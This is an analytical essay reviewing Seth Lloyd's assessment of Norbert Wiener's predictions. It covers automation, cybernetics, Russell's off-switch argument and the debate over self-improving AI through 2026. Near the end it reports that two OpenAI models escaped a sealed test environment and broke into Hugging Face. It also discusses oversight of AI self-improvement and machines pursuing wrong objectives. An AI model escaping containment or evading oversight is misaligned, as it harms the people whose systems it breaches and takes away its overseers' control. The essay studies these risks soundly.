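Lloyd writes that Wiener, like nearly everyone else in 1950, greatly underestimated digital computers. Wiener thought their price would fall from hundreds of thousands of dollars to tens of thousands, and he did not foresee the explosion of computing power that followed the transistor.

In the 1954 edition, Wiener goes somewhat further than Lloyd reports. He reasoned that much of a computer's price covered design work, because almost every computer was a new model. If a manufacturer settled on one design and built tens of copies, each would cost no more than tens of thousands of dollars. A smaller computer that could control a factory would probably cost no more than a few thousand. He added that every machine contained many identical parts, so even a few dozen machines would allow the parts to be mass-produced.

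Wiener's forecast was reasonable for about 15 years. The PDP-8, a small computer used in laboratories and factories, sold for about $18,000 in 1965. Then manufacturers learned to put thousands of transistors on one chip, and a simple controller now costs a few dollars. Wiener foresaw that the same parts would become cheaper to make, but not that parts would keep shrinking.

Lloyd excuses Wiener because "the transistor hadn't been invented yet". The excuse holds for *Cybernetics*, most of which Wiener wrote in 1947, but not for *The Human Use of Human Beings*. Bell Labs built the first transistor in December 1947 and announced it in 1948, yet the book's revised edition of 1954 still presented the vacuum tube as the device behind a new industrial revolution.

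Gershenfeld's chapter explains that Wiener missed the advantage of digital symbols over analog signals. Analog signals, Wiener's specialty, pick up errors as they travel, and analog computers accumulate errors as they run. Shannon in 1948 and John von Neumann in 1952 showed that digital symbols can avoid this. If the noise is below a certain threshold, each equal addition of hardware divides the chance of an error by the same factor, for example from 0.1 to 0.01 to 0.001. This is why a chip with a billion transistors can work. Wiener's book mentions Shannon for his thoughts on chess and von Neumann for game theory, but not for this work.

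Wiener foresaw that digital computers would change society. The philosopher Terrell Ward Bynum, in *Norbert Wiener's Vision*, credits him with realizing that computers and feedback together had enormous social and ethical implications. But Wiener misjudged how powerful and cheap computers would become.

The chess example is less fair to Wiener. Lloyd says Wiener predicted in 1948 that computers would look two or three moves ahead, but Wiener was sketching a program that someone could already build, not setting a limit on future ones. In 1960 he reported that programs played a fair amateur game and that friends in the field expected master-level chess in 10 to 25 years, but he declined to make his own forecast. The program Belle earned a US master's rating in 1983, within his friends' range.

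### Artificial limbs

Wiener thought artificial limbs would work much better if they exchanged signals with the wearer's nervous system. Lloyd calls the concept excellent but says Wiener badly underestimated the difficulty, since such limbs were still in the very early stages almost 70 years later.

In *Cybernetics*, Wiener gave a more modest version of his proposal, which was to put strain or pressure gauges in the joints and sole of an artificial leg and send their readings to vibrators on healthy skin. This needs no connection to a nerve, and he saw no difficulty in it that couldn't be overcome.

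Direct connections have improved since Lloyd wrote his essay. In July 2025, a team led by Hugh Herr at MIT described in Science a powered knee that attaches to a titanium rod in the thighbone. The wearer controls it through electrodes on the remaining muscles. Surgeons also reconnect pairs of muscles so that one stretches when the other contracts, which restores some sense of the limb's position. Only two people in the study had the complete system, and Lloyd's description still fits the limbs most amputees wear.

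### Automatic factories and unemployment

Lloyd credits Wiener with predicting that automation would make factories more productive and displace many workers. Wiener recalled in 1954 that he had been convinced since 1940 that automatic factories were coming soon. His example was an automobile plant run by a computer. The computer would take readings from photoelectric cells, thermometers and gauges, and operate motors, valves and clutches. The readings would also show the results of each step, so the computer could correct its own work.

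Wiener predicted that the computer would take over much of the bookkeeping and quality control too. "The machine plays no favorites between manual labor and white-collar labor," he wrote. He thought the corner grocery and garage would escape automation, and that varied crops and changeable weather would partly protect farm workers. He estimated that the new machines would take 10 to 20 years to become established, barring a major war or political upheaval.

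Wiener predicted "an abrupt and final cessation" of the demand for purely repetitive factory labor, and unemployment worse than in the 1930s. In a 1949 essay, which the journalist John Markoff later described in the New York Times, he warned of "an industrial revolution of unmitigated cruelty" if factories adopted the new machines without changing how they valued workers. By 1964, in *God & Golem, Inc.*, he considered unemployment from automation "no longer conjectural".

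Lloyd says that these events "did indeed come to pass", which is only partly true. General Motors installed the first industrial robot in 1961, within the 10 to 20 years Wiener predicted, and machines did displace many workers. But factory employment in the United States did not peak until 1979, and the mass unemployment he forecast did not happen. Wiener was much better at describing the automatic factory than at predicting its effect on the total number of jobs.

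### What Wiener meant by control

Lloyd argues that Wiener's emphasis on control kept him from foreseeing a world in which "innovation and self-organization bubble up from the bottom". A blogger who reposted the Slate version as *Norbert Wiener’s Human Use of Human Beings is more relevant than ever* wondered whether Lloyd had misunderstood the word "control".

In cybernetics, control often means mutual regulation. The governor on James Watt's steam engine has two balls that the engine spins. When the engine runs too fast, the balls fly outward and move a lever that reduces the steam. Control therefore runs in both directions. In slides for a conference on Wiener, Pangaro (2021) says cybernetics offers models of "regulation in complex adaptive systems".

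In the 1950 edition, Wiener also criticized organizations in which all orders come from the top and none return, an ideal he attributed to "many Fascists, Strong Men in Business, and Government". He called the book a protest against this "inhuman use of human beings".

Wiener also wrote about self-organization. His 1960 article calls the brain a self-organizing system that can modify itself into a new machine. The second edition of *Cybernetics* (1961) has a chapter on brain waves and self-organizing systems. It explains how oscillators with slightly different rhythms can pull each other into step without a central clock, as generators on a power grid do.

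These texts refute the idea that Wiener could imagine only order imposed from above, but Lloyd has a stronger case on innovation. Oscillators that synchronize do not invent anything, and the 1954 edition describes machine design moving from skilled shop workers to research laboratories. Heims notes that Wiener tended to see only destruction in positive feedback, in which a change amplifies itself, although it can also produce complex and stable patterns. Gershenfeld complains that Wiener saw the threat of automation but missed how access to automatic tools can empower individuals. Wiener came closest to that idea when he observed that small electric motors let machines run without a factory's central steam engine and made a return to cottage industry possible.

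As he had in 2001, Lloyd calls the wider applications of cybernetics, to fields such as law, language and government, "an almost unequivocal failure". Wiener had promised little from its use in the social sciences. In *Cybernetics* he rejected some friends' hopes for its social benefits as false, partly because social statistics rarely cover long periods under constant conditions. He saw only "a very slight hope" that a better understanding of society would outweigh the new technology's tendency to concentrate power.

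### The warnings that Lloyd thinks still hold

Wiener feared that authoritarian governments would exploit the new machines, and that democracies would become more authoritarian in opposing those governments. In the early 1950s he saw this happening in the United States, where Senator Joseph McCarthy's campaign against communists encouraged what Wiener considered blind and excessive secrecy. Lloyd's modern example is a global totalitarian regime that controls the entire Internet. In *Why Technologists Fail to Think of Moderation as a Virtue*, a review of *Possible Minds*, Selinger (2019) agrees that the danger persists and points to American competition with China, which could make surveillance technologies such as facial recognition harder to resist.

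Wiener also saw nuclear missiles as a recipe for the suicide of the human species. He compared humanity's exploitation of the planet to the Mad Tea Party in *Alice in Wonderland*, because people lay waste to one place and move on to the next. Lloyd applies the comparison to global warming. He thinks Wiener would welcome the progress in alternative energy but doubt that politics would solve the problem in time.

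The roboticist Rodney Brooks, a former director of MIT's computer science laboratory, thinks matters may be worse than Wiener's worst fears. In his chapter, Brooks agrees that machines have helped some people abuse others, and he describes two further dangers. One comes from storing a program's instructions and data in the same memory. An attacker can send an input too long for its allotted space, which overflows and replaces some of the instructions. Power grids, banks and voting systems all depend on software open to attack.

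Brooks's other example is a web browser that remembers each page a user requests. The company behind it can combine this record with purchases, posts and location data to infer things the user never agreed to reveal. Companies do this for profit, and some governments do it to suppress dissent. Wiener did not foresee modern computing, so his warnings had gaps too, which makes Lloyd's division between failed predictions and lasting warnings less clear.

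Pinker is more hopeful. Selinger says Pinker expects open societies to resist the worst abuses because rational arguments will persuade people to use technology responsibly. Selinger finds this naive, since people disagree about what a rational response to surveillance would be.

### The purpose put into the machine

Lloyd does not discuss the warning at the center of Wiener's 1960 article. Wiener began by rejecting the common belief that a machine can never do more than its makers put into it, since the checkers program had already beaten its programmer. He also warned that machines work faster than people, who may understand what a machine is doing only after the damage is done.

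Wiener compared this with ataxia, a condition in which a patient's muscles work but the brain gets no signals from them about the body's position. The patient is strong enough to stand but cannot. Similarly, people may be able to turn off a machine but not know in time that they should. In Wiener's example, the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum productivity and goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsold bottles, having learned six months too late that production should have stopped.

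Wiener concluded that before starting a machine we cannot easily stop, we must be sure that "the purpose put into the machine" is the one we want. His gravest example was a learning machine that controls nuclear weapons. It could not learn from real wars, because humanity would not survive enough of them, so it would have to train on war games. If the rules for winning differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points in a war the country did not survive. Lloyd recalls Wiener's fear of nuclear war but does not mention that Wiener connected it with machine learning.

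Wiener's 1960 article also contradicts one of Lloyd's guesses. Lloyd suspects that Wiener would now see machine intelligence as evolving alongside our own, "rather than regarding machine intelligence as a threat". But Wiener wrote that as machines grew more capable, the catastrophe of their dominance "comes nearer and nearer". He compared them to slaves. Owners want slaves to be both intelligent and obedient, but he argued that complete intelligence and complete obedience are incompatible.

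Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, bases his chapter in *Possible Minds* on the 1960 warning. He also reads the 1950 book differently from Lloyd. In Russell's reading, Wiener thought the machines of the near future were too limited to rule anyone, but feared that human elites would use them to control everyone else. The danger from machines with the wrong objectives would come later. Russell illustrates that danger with King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then found that his food and drink did too.

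Russell's proposed remedy is to build machines that are uncertain about what people want. In his example, Harriet values p paper clips and s staples at θp + (1 − θ)s, where θ = 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. Her robot, Robby, knows the formula but not θ. Harriet first makes two paper clips, two staples or one of each. Robby then makes 90 paper clips, 90 staples or 50 of each. If Harriet makes two staples, Robby responds with 90 staples, worth 0.51 × 90 = 45.9 to her. She does better to make one of each, because that teaches Robby to make 50 of each, worth 50.

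The same uncertainty can give a machine a reason to leave its off switch alone. Suppose a robot is considering an action that is equally likely to be worth 10 or −10 to its owner. If it acts immediately, the average result is 0. If it waits, and the owner allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is harmful, the average is 5. A robot that is certain of its objective gains nothing by waiting. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, again argues that giving machines fixed objectives will become untenable in practice, because people cannot specify them completely and correctly.

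Russell acknowledges that human behavior is an unreliable guide to preferences. Chess players who lose, for example, don't do so on purpose. The off-switch calculation assumes that the owner can recognize a harmful action in time to stop it. Uncertainty can lead a machine to accept correction, but people may still not know when to intervene, which is the problem Wiener illustrated with ataxia.

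## Lloyd's 2019 case against the singularity and what has happened since

Russell proposed his remedy for machines that might one day surpass people, but Lloyd doubted that such machines were coming soon. In the second half of his essay, he based his case on the record of past forecasts, the limits of hardware, the state of software and robots, and the way machines learn.

### The record of forecasts

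Lloyd starts with Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, who wrote in his 1965 book *The Shape of Automation* that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. They were still far from that in 1985, but some of Simon's other forecasts came true late. In 1958 he and Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. Computers did both nearly 30 years late. A program proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s, in 1996, and Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997.

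To show how far robots lagged behind chess programs, Lloyd writes that the best room-cleaning robot at the time of Deep Blue's victory in 1997 was a Roomba. But iRobot, which Rodney Brooks co-founded, didn't start selling the Roomba until 2002. The error doesn't weaken Lloyd's argument, because household robots in 1997 were even worse than he remembered.

Lloyd also says that Wiener's failures of prediction should make people take the singularity "with a grain of salt". This is an odd lesson, because the main failure he describes is that Wiener expected too little of computers. Lloyd writes that when he builds quantum computers, steps he expects to be easy turn out to be impossible, and vice versa, which is a reason to distrust confident dates for the singularity, whether early or late.

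Lloyd credits the idea of a singularity to the mathematician John von Neumann, and quotes him as predicting that technological progress would become "incomprehensively rapid and complicated". The usual source for von Neumann's idea, *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (Ulam, 1958), an obituary by a close friend, words it differently. Ulam summarizes rather than quotes a conversation about accelerating technology that seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". He mentions no exponential curve and no overtaking of human abilities, though Lloyd attributes both to von Neumann. Singularity Weblog's *John von Neumann and the Original Vision of the Technological Singularity* gives almost the same phrase as Lloyd and calls it von Neumann's working definition.

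Von Neumann's 1955 essay *Can we survive technology* described a "rapidly maturing crisis", which he blamed on a world that had become too small and too poorly organized for its technology. In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good made the argument that Lloyd most needed to answer, about machines that design better machines.

### Hardware and the brain

Lloyd writes, "No exponential increase lasts forever," and compares Moore's law to an atomic explosion, which grows until it runs out of fuel. The comparison is less reassuring than he intended, because the effect of growth depends on how far it goes before it stops. The Hiroshima bomb blew itself apart after less than 2% of its uranium had split, and it still destroyed the city.

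Lloyd was right that some of the growth had already stopped. Processor speeds leveled off at around three gigahertz in the early 2000s because faster chips would have melted. Transistors smaller than about five nanometers leak current through quantum tunneling. Lloyd put it better in his October 2019 talk, *Communal Intelligence*, than in the essay, saying that Moore's law was "fragmenting" into different kinds of machine rather than ending. These included the graphics chips that researchers already used for neural networks, which have accounted for most of the growth since.

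In the talk he also estimated the brain's speed. The brain has about 10^11 neurons and 10^15 synapses, the connections between them. If each synapse acts 100 times a second, the total is 10^17 operations per second, a hundred times his 2001 guess. He expected machines to reach that speed, with a memory of about 10^15 bits, within "the next half century or so", while in the essay he gave two to four decades.

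Machines had already reached the capacity Lloyd specified. The fastest supercomputer of 2019, Summit at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, ran at 1.5 × 10^17 arithmetic operations per second. Its main and graphics memory together held about 2 × 10^16 bits, about 20 times Lloyd's requirement. In 2015, Lloyd himself had estimated the computing power of the big Internet companies at an exaflop (10^18 operations per second), ten times that of a brain.

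| Computers | Operations per second | Brains, by Lloyd's 2019 figure |
|---|---|---|
| The 500 fastest supercomputers, November 2014 | 3.1 × 10^17 | 3 |
| Big Internet companies, Lloyd's 2015 figure | 10^18 | 10 |
| Summit, 2019 | 1.5 × 10^17 | 1.5 |
| Largest AI data center, 2026 | 1.5 × 10^21 | 15,000 |

An arithmetic operation also takes many bit flips, so a count of bit flips would put the machines further ahead.

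Lloyd may have had a more efficient machine in mind, since he said later in the discussion that the hard problem was energy. Summit drew about 10 million watts, and a brain uses about 20. Summit needed roughly 340,000 times as much energy per operation as a brain. If efficiency doubled every two years, closing that gap would take 37 years, which is close to his forecast, though he did not state the forecast in terms of efficiency.

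The early arrival of brain-speed hardware supports another of Lloyd's arguments, that raw processing power is not the same as sophisticated processing, since Summit had the speed but did not think like a person. Lloyd added that brains are far more varied and complex than scientists knew in Wiener's time. He had asked the neuroscientist Tomaso Poggio whether computers would soon emulate a brain, and Poggio replied, "Not a chance." Even if Poggio was right, a machine may not need to emulate a brain to outperform one, since Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess without playing the way he did.

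### Software that hardly improves

Lloyd writes that computers have become exponentially faster while their programs have often not advanced at all. His example is Microsoft Word, which he thinks peaked in 1995 and has been getting worse since then as features were added.

Many Word users would agree with Lloyd, but his point generalizes poorly to machine learning. In 2020, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown at OpenAI measured how much computation it took to train a network to the accuracy of AlexNet, the image recognizer that set off the deep learning boom in 2012. By 2019, that amount had fallen by a factor of 44. Moore's law would have cut the cost of the computation only about elevenfold over the same seven years, so software had improved faster than hardware in the years before Lloyd wrote.

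Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured the effects of better data and better model designs separately. They took a published recipe for building a language model and a public collection of training text from each year between 2019 and 2025. They trained models on different combinations of the two, using up to 10^19 operations, and scored them on ten fairly easy tests. Better data made training 12 times more efficient over the period, and better model designs made it 3.7 times more efficient. If the two gains multiply, training became about 44 times more efficient in six years, doubling every 13 months.

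That split partly supports Lloyd, since most of the gain came from choosing and cleaning text rather than from cleverer programs. The models were also tiny by the standards of the leading companies, and some improvements only help at large scale. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), written by the chief science officer of Anthropic, one of those companies, includes a chart of the company's pretraining loss, a score that falls as models get better at compressing text. The loss has fallen over time, but bigger computers can lower it as well as better software can. The gains in training efficiency are clearer evidence, and they show that Lloyd was wrong about software in machine learning.

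### Robots, examples and chess

Lloyd thought deep learning reproduced only one part of human intelligence, the pattern recognition done by the brain's cortex. It had beaten the world champion at Go but could not enable a robot to tidy a room. Robots could make precise welds, he wrote, but "they still can't tie their own shoes".

In 2024 researchers at Google DeepMind showed a two-armed robot tying a shoelace, using a system they had trained on about 26,000 human demonstrations of five tasks. In April 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed robots tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes they had not encountered in training. Lloyd's two examples therefore stopped supporting his case after about six years. Both systems still made many mistakes, however, so the demonstrations are weaker evidence against his broader claim that robots lacked anything like human ability across a wide range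 of movements.

The number of demonstrations fits Lloyd's next argument rather well. Some people feared that computers would improve their own software and quickly become superhuman. Lloyd replied that machines were increasingly learning the way people do, from many examples and often with a teacher, and that education "is as hard and slow for computers as it is for teenagers".

A counterexample had appeared in *Science* two months before *Possible Minds*. DeepMind's program AlphaZero started with the rules of chess and no human games. It played 44 million games against itself in nine hours and overtook Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, after about four hours. A person playing ten games a day would need 12,000 years to play that many. Lloyd was right that the machine needed far more examples than a teenager, but it got through them so fast that this hardly mattered. Once a machine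 has learned something, its owner can also copy it, whereas each student has to be taught separately.

Chess offers a faster test of Lloyd's claim that computers and people are complementary. Lloyd writes that the world's best players are "humans working together with computers". That was a fair description in 2005, when two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament that allowed any mixture of people and machines, finishing ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. By 2019 the leading programs were so strong that a human partner could seldom improve their moves at normal playing speed. Teams of people and computers still compete in top correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may consult programs, but the people can add little and nearly every game now ends in a draw.

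Lloyd's remarks about shoelaces and tidy rooms are open to an objection that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman raised against claims about what AI cannot do. In a comment that appears on Edge's *The Possible Minds Conference*, Kahneman recalled that his teacher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel said in the 1950s that computers would "never" understand language, then explained that by "never" he meant at least 50 years. Kahneman thought such claims were trivial if they referred to the present, and that nobody had defended them as claims about the next 30 years.

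### The exchange with Chalmers

At the conference where Lloyd gave his talk, the philosopher David Chalmers put the case for self-improving AI to him directly. The transcript published with Lloyd's talk gives the argument in a few sentences:

1. Machines will reach human level in a wide range of abilities, and one of these is the ability to create AI.
2. Once they are slightly better than people at creating AI, they will create systems slightly better than any that people can create.
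3. Those systems will in turn create systems better than themselves.
4. Repeating the process leads to superintelligence.

Frank Wilczek, a Nobel laureate in physics, answered that growth can level off as it approaches a limit. Suppose the first generation designed by machines improves by ten points on some scale, and each later gain is half the one before. The gains of 10, 5, 2.5 and so on will never total more than 20. If each gain is at least as large as the last, nothing in the process itself stops the growth. Wilczek expected progress on some problems to be very slow, and cited P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Chalmers replied that he did not need a singularity to be inevitable, because even a 10% chance would be interesting enough.

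W. Daniel Hillis, who designed an early parallel supercomputer, disputed the first step. He said that intelligence has many dimensions and that something could be incredibly smart yet unable to make a remotely smart machine. Chalmers answered that abilities tend to be correlated, so if skill at creating AI grew rapidly, related skills would grow too.

 

Lloyd replied that the process is "not going to go off to infinity", because computation is physical and there is a limit to how fast ordinary matter can compute. This was a fair answer, since Chalmers had used the word infinity. But it does not refute Chalmers's conclusion, because Lloyd's own limit for a kilogram of ordinary matter equals the computing speed of 10^23 brains.

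Lloyd had a better example in human population. If growth depends on the number of possible meetings between people, it is proportional to the square of the population, N:

dN/dt = aN², which gives N = 1/(a(T − t))

Each doubling then takes half as long as the one before, and N becomes infinite at date T. Lloyd put that date at about 2070. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, who had edited the proceedings of the early cybernetics conferences, worked with two colleagues to calculate it as Friday, November 13, 2026. That day has now passed with about 8.3 billion people alive, and population growth is slowing after centuries of following a trend that pointed to a singularity.

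Yet Lloyd also told the group that people were already using neural networks to design the next generation of programming systems, and that this was "not some science fiction." He was in effect conceding part of Chalmers's first step.

### Self-improvement in 2026

AI companies now describe this as ordinary work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says that AI systems have begun to automate more of the process of building themselves. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which AI systems try to reproduce published research. They succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and almost every time 15 months later.

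How much this speeds up research is harder to establish. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied the question with access to Anthropic's internal evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. METR estimated that research had accelerated over the past year and that AI accounted for 80% of the acceleration.

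Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks the true share is below 50%. Researchers need computers to test their ideas, and a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy more. He uses a model in which progress is proportional to

(research labor)^0.55 × (research computing)^0.45

If AI quadruples the labor but computing stays the same, progress is only 2.1 times as fast, compared with four times as fast if both quadruple. Lloyd's point about slow education still applies in another form, because even a brilliant machine has to wait for its experiments to finish.

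Researchers still disagree about whether software improvements alone could sustain an intelligence explosion. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) examines one reason for doubt. Some new methods help little in small training runs but a great deal in large ones, so part of what looks like better software depends on growing hardware. If the hardware stopped growing, progress would slow. Davidson accepts this but expects the effect to be small, because he guesses that companies measure their progress every few months, and hardware changes little in that time.

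Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its combined index of tests grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two, with the acceleration starting in April 2024. Epoch AI links the timing to reasoning models and greater use of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The acceleration is not evidence that AI itself caused it.

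OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, went further in July 2026 and said the world was now in the singularity. Riemer and Peter (2026) reject the claim in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*. Kaplan's position is more useful for judging Lloyd. He writes that developers must avoid self-improvement without human oversight, and he discusses limits that companies could agree not to cross until they can monitor their systems better, though he does not announce a singularity. In 2019 Lloyd saw no need for such precautions. He was still doubtful in 2025, when he and Reilly argued that scaling up current designs would not lead to artificial general intelligence.

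### Communal intelligence and surveillance

Lloyd's talk took its title from his view that people owe their power more to language and cooperation than to individual brains. He expected AI to join this shared intelligence, as writing and printing had. He said that writing put the reciters of long poems out of work and that people used their minds for other things.

Lloyd called the fear of a malign AI taking over society "silly" because he thought such a machine was centuries away. He gave no calculation for this estimate, although he expected hardware to match the brain within 50 years. He advised treating intelligent machines kindly, citing Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* as a warning to creators who do not. Kindness might help with a creature that resents its treatment, but it would not have helped the owner of Wiener's bottle factory, whose machine did exactly what he had asked.

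The essay also described harmful programs as mindless malware. In July 2026, seven years after the talk, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a sealed environment during a test of their hacking skills, reached the Internet and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes an expert who says the break-in does not prove that the singularity has arrived. The break-in does not show malice either, but the models were not mindless.

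Lloyd worried more about the people who own the machines. He said that companies used most of the world's AI to sell things nobody needed, and that he kept getting advertisements for artificial hips after both of his had been replaced. The political scientist Robert Axelrod suggested that the advertisements might be better targeted than they seemed, because Lloyd probably knew many other people who needed new hips. Lloyd was more afraid that a company like Google would let a government like China's use its data, which he thought would be in some ways much worse than *1984*.

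Governments were already using automated surveillance in 2019. In May, Human Rights Watch described a police system in Xinjiang that flagged residents for behavior such as using too much electricity. In September, Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment found that at least 75 of the 176 countries he examined were using AI for surveillance. His count included democracies and did not measure how heavily each country used the technology.

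Language models have since made it easier to analyze what the cameras and phones collect. In February 2025 OpenAI banned accounts, apparently from China, whose users had asked ChatGPT to help with code for a tool that monitored social media for protests in the West. The same year, American immigration officers began using a phone app that identifies people by their faces.
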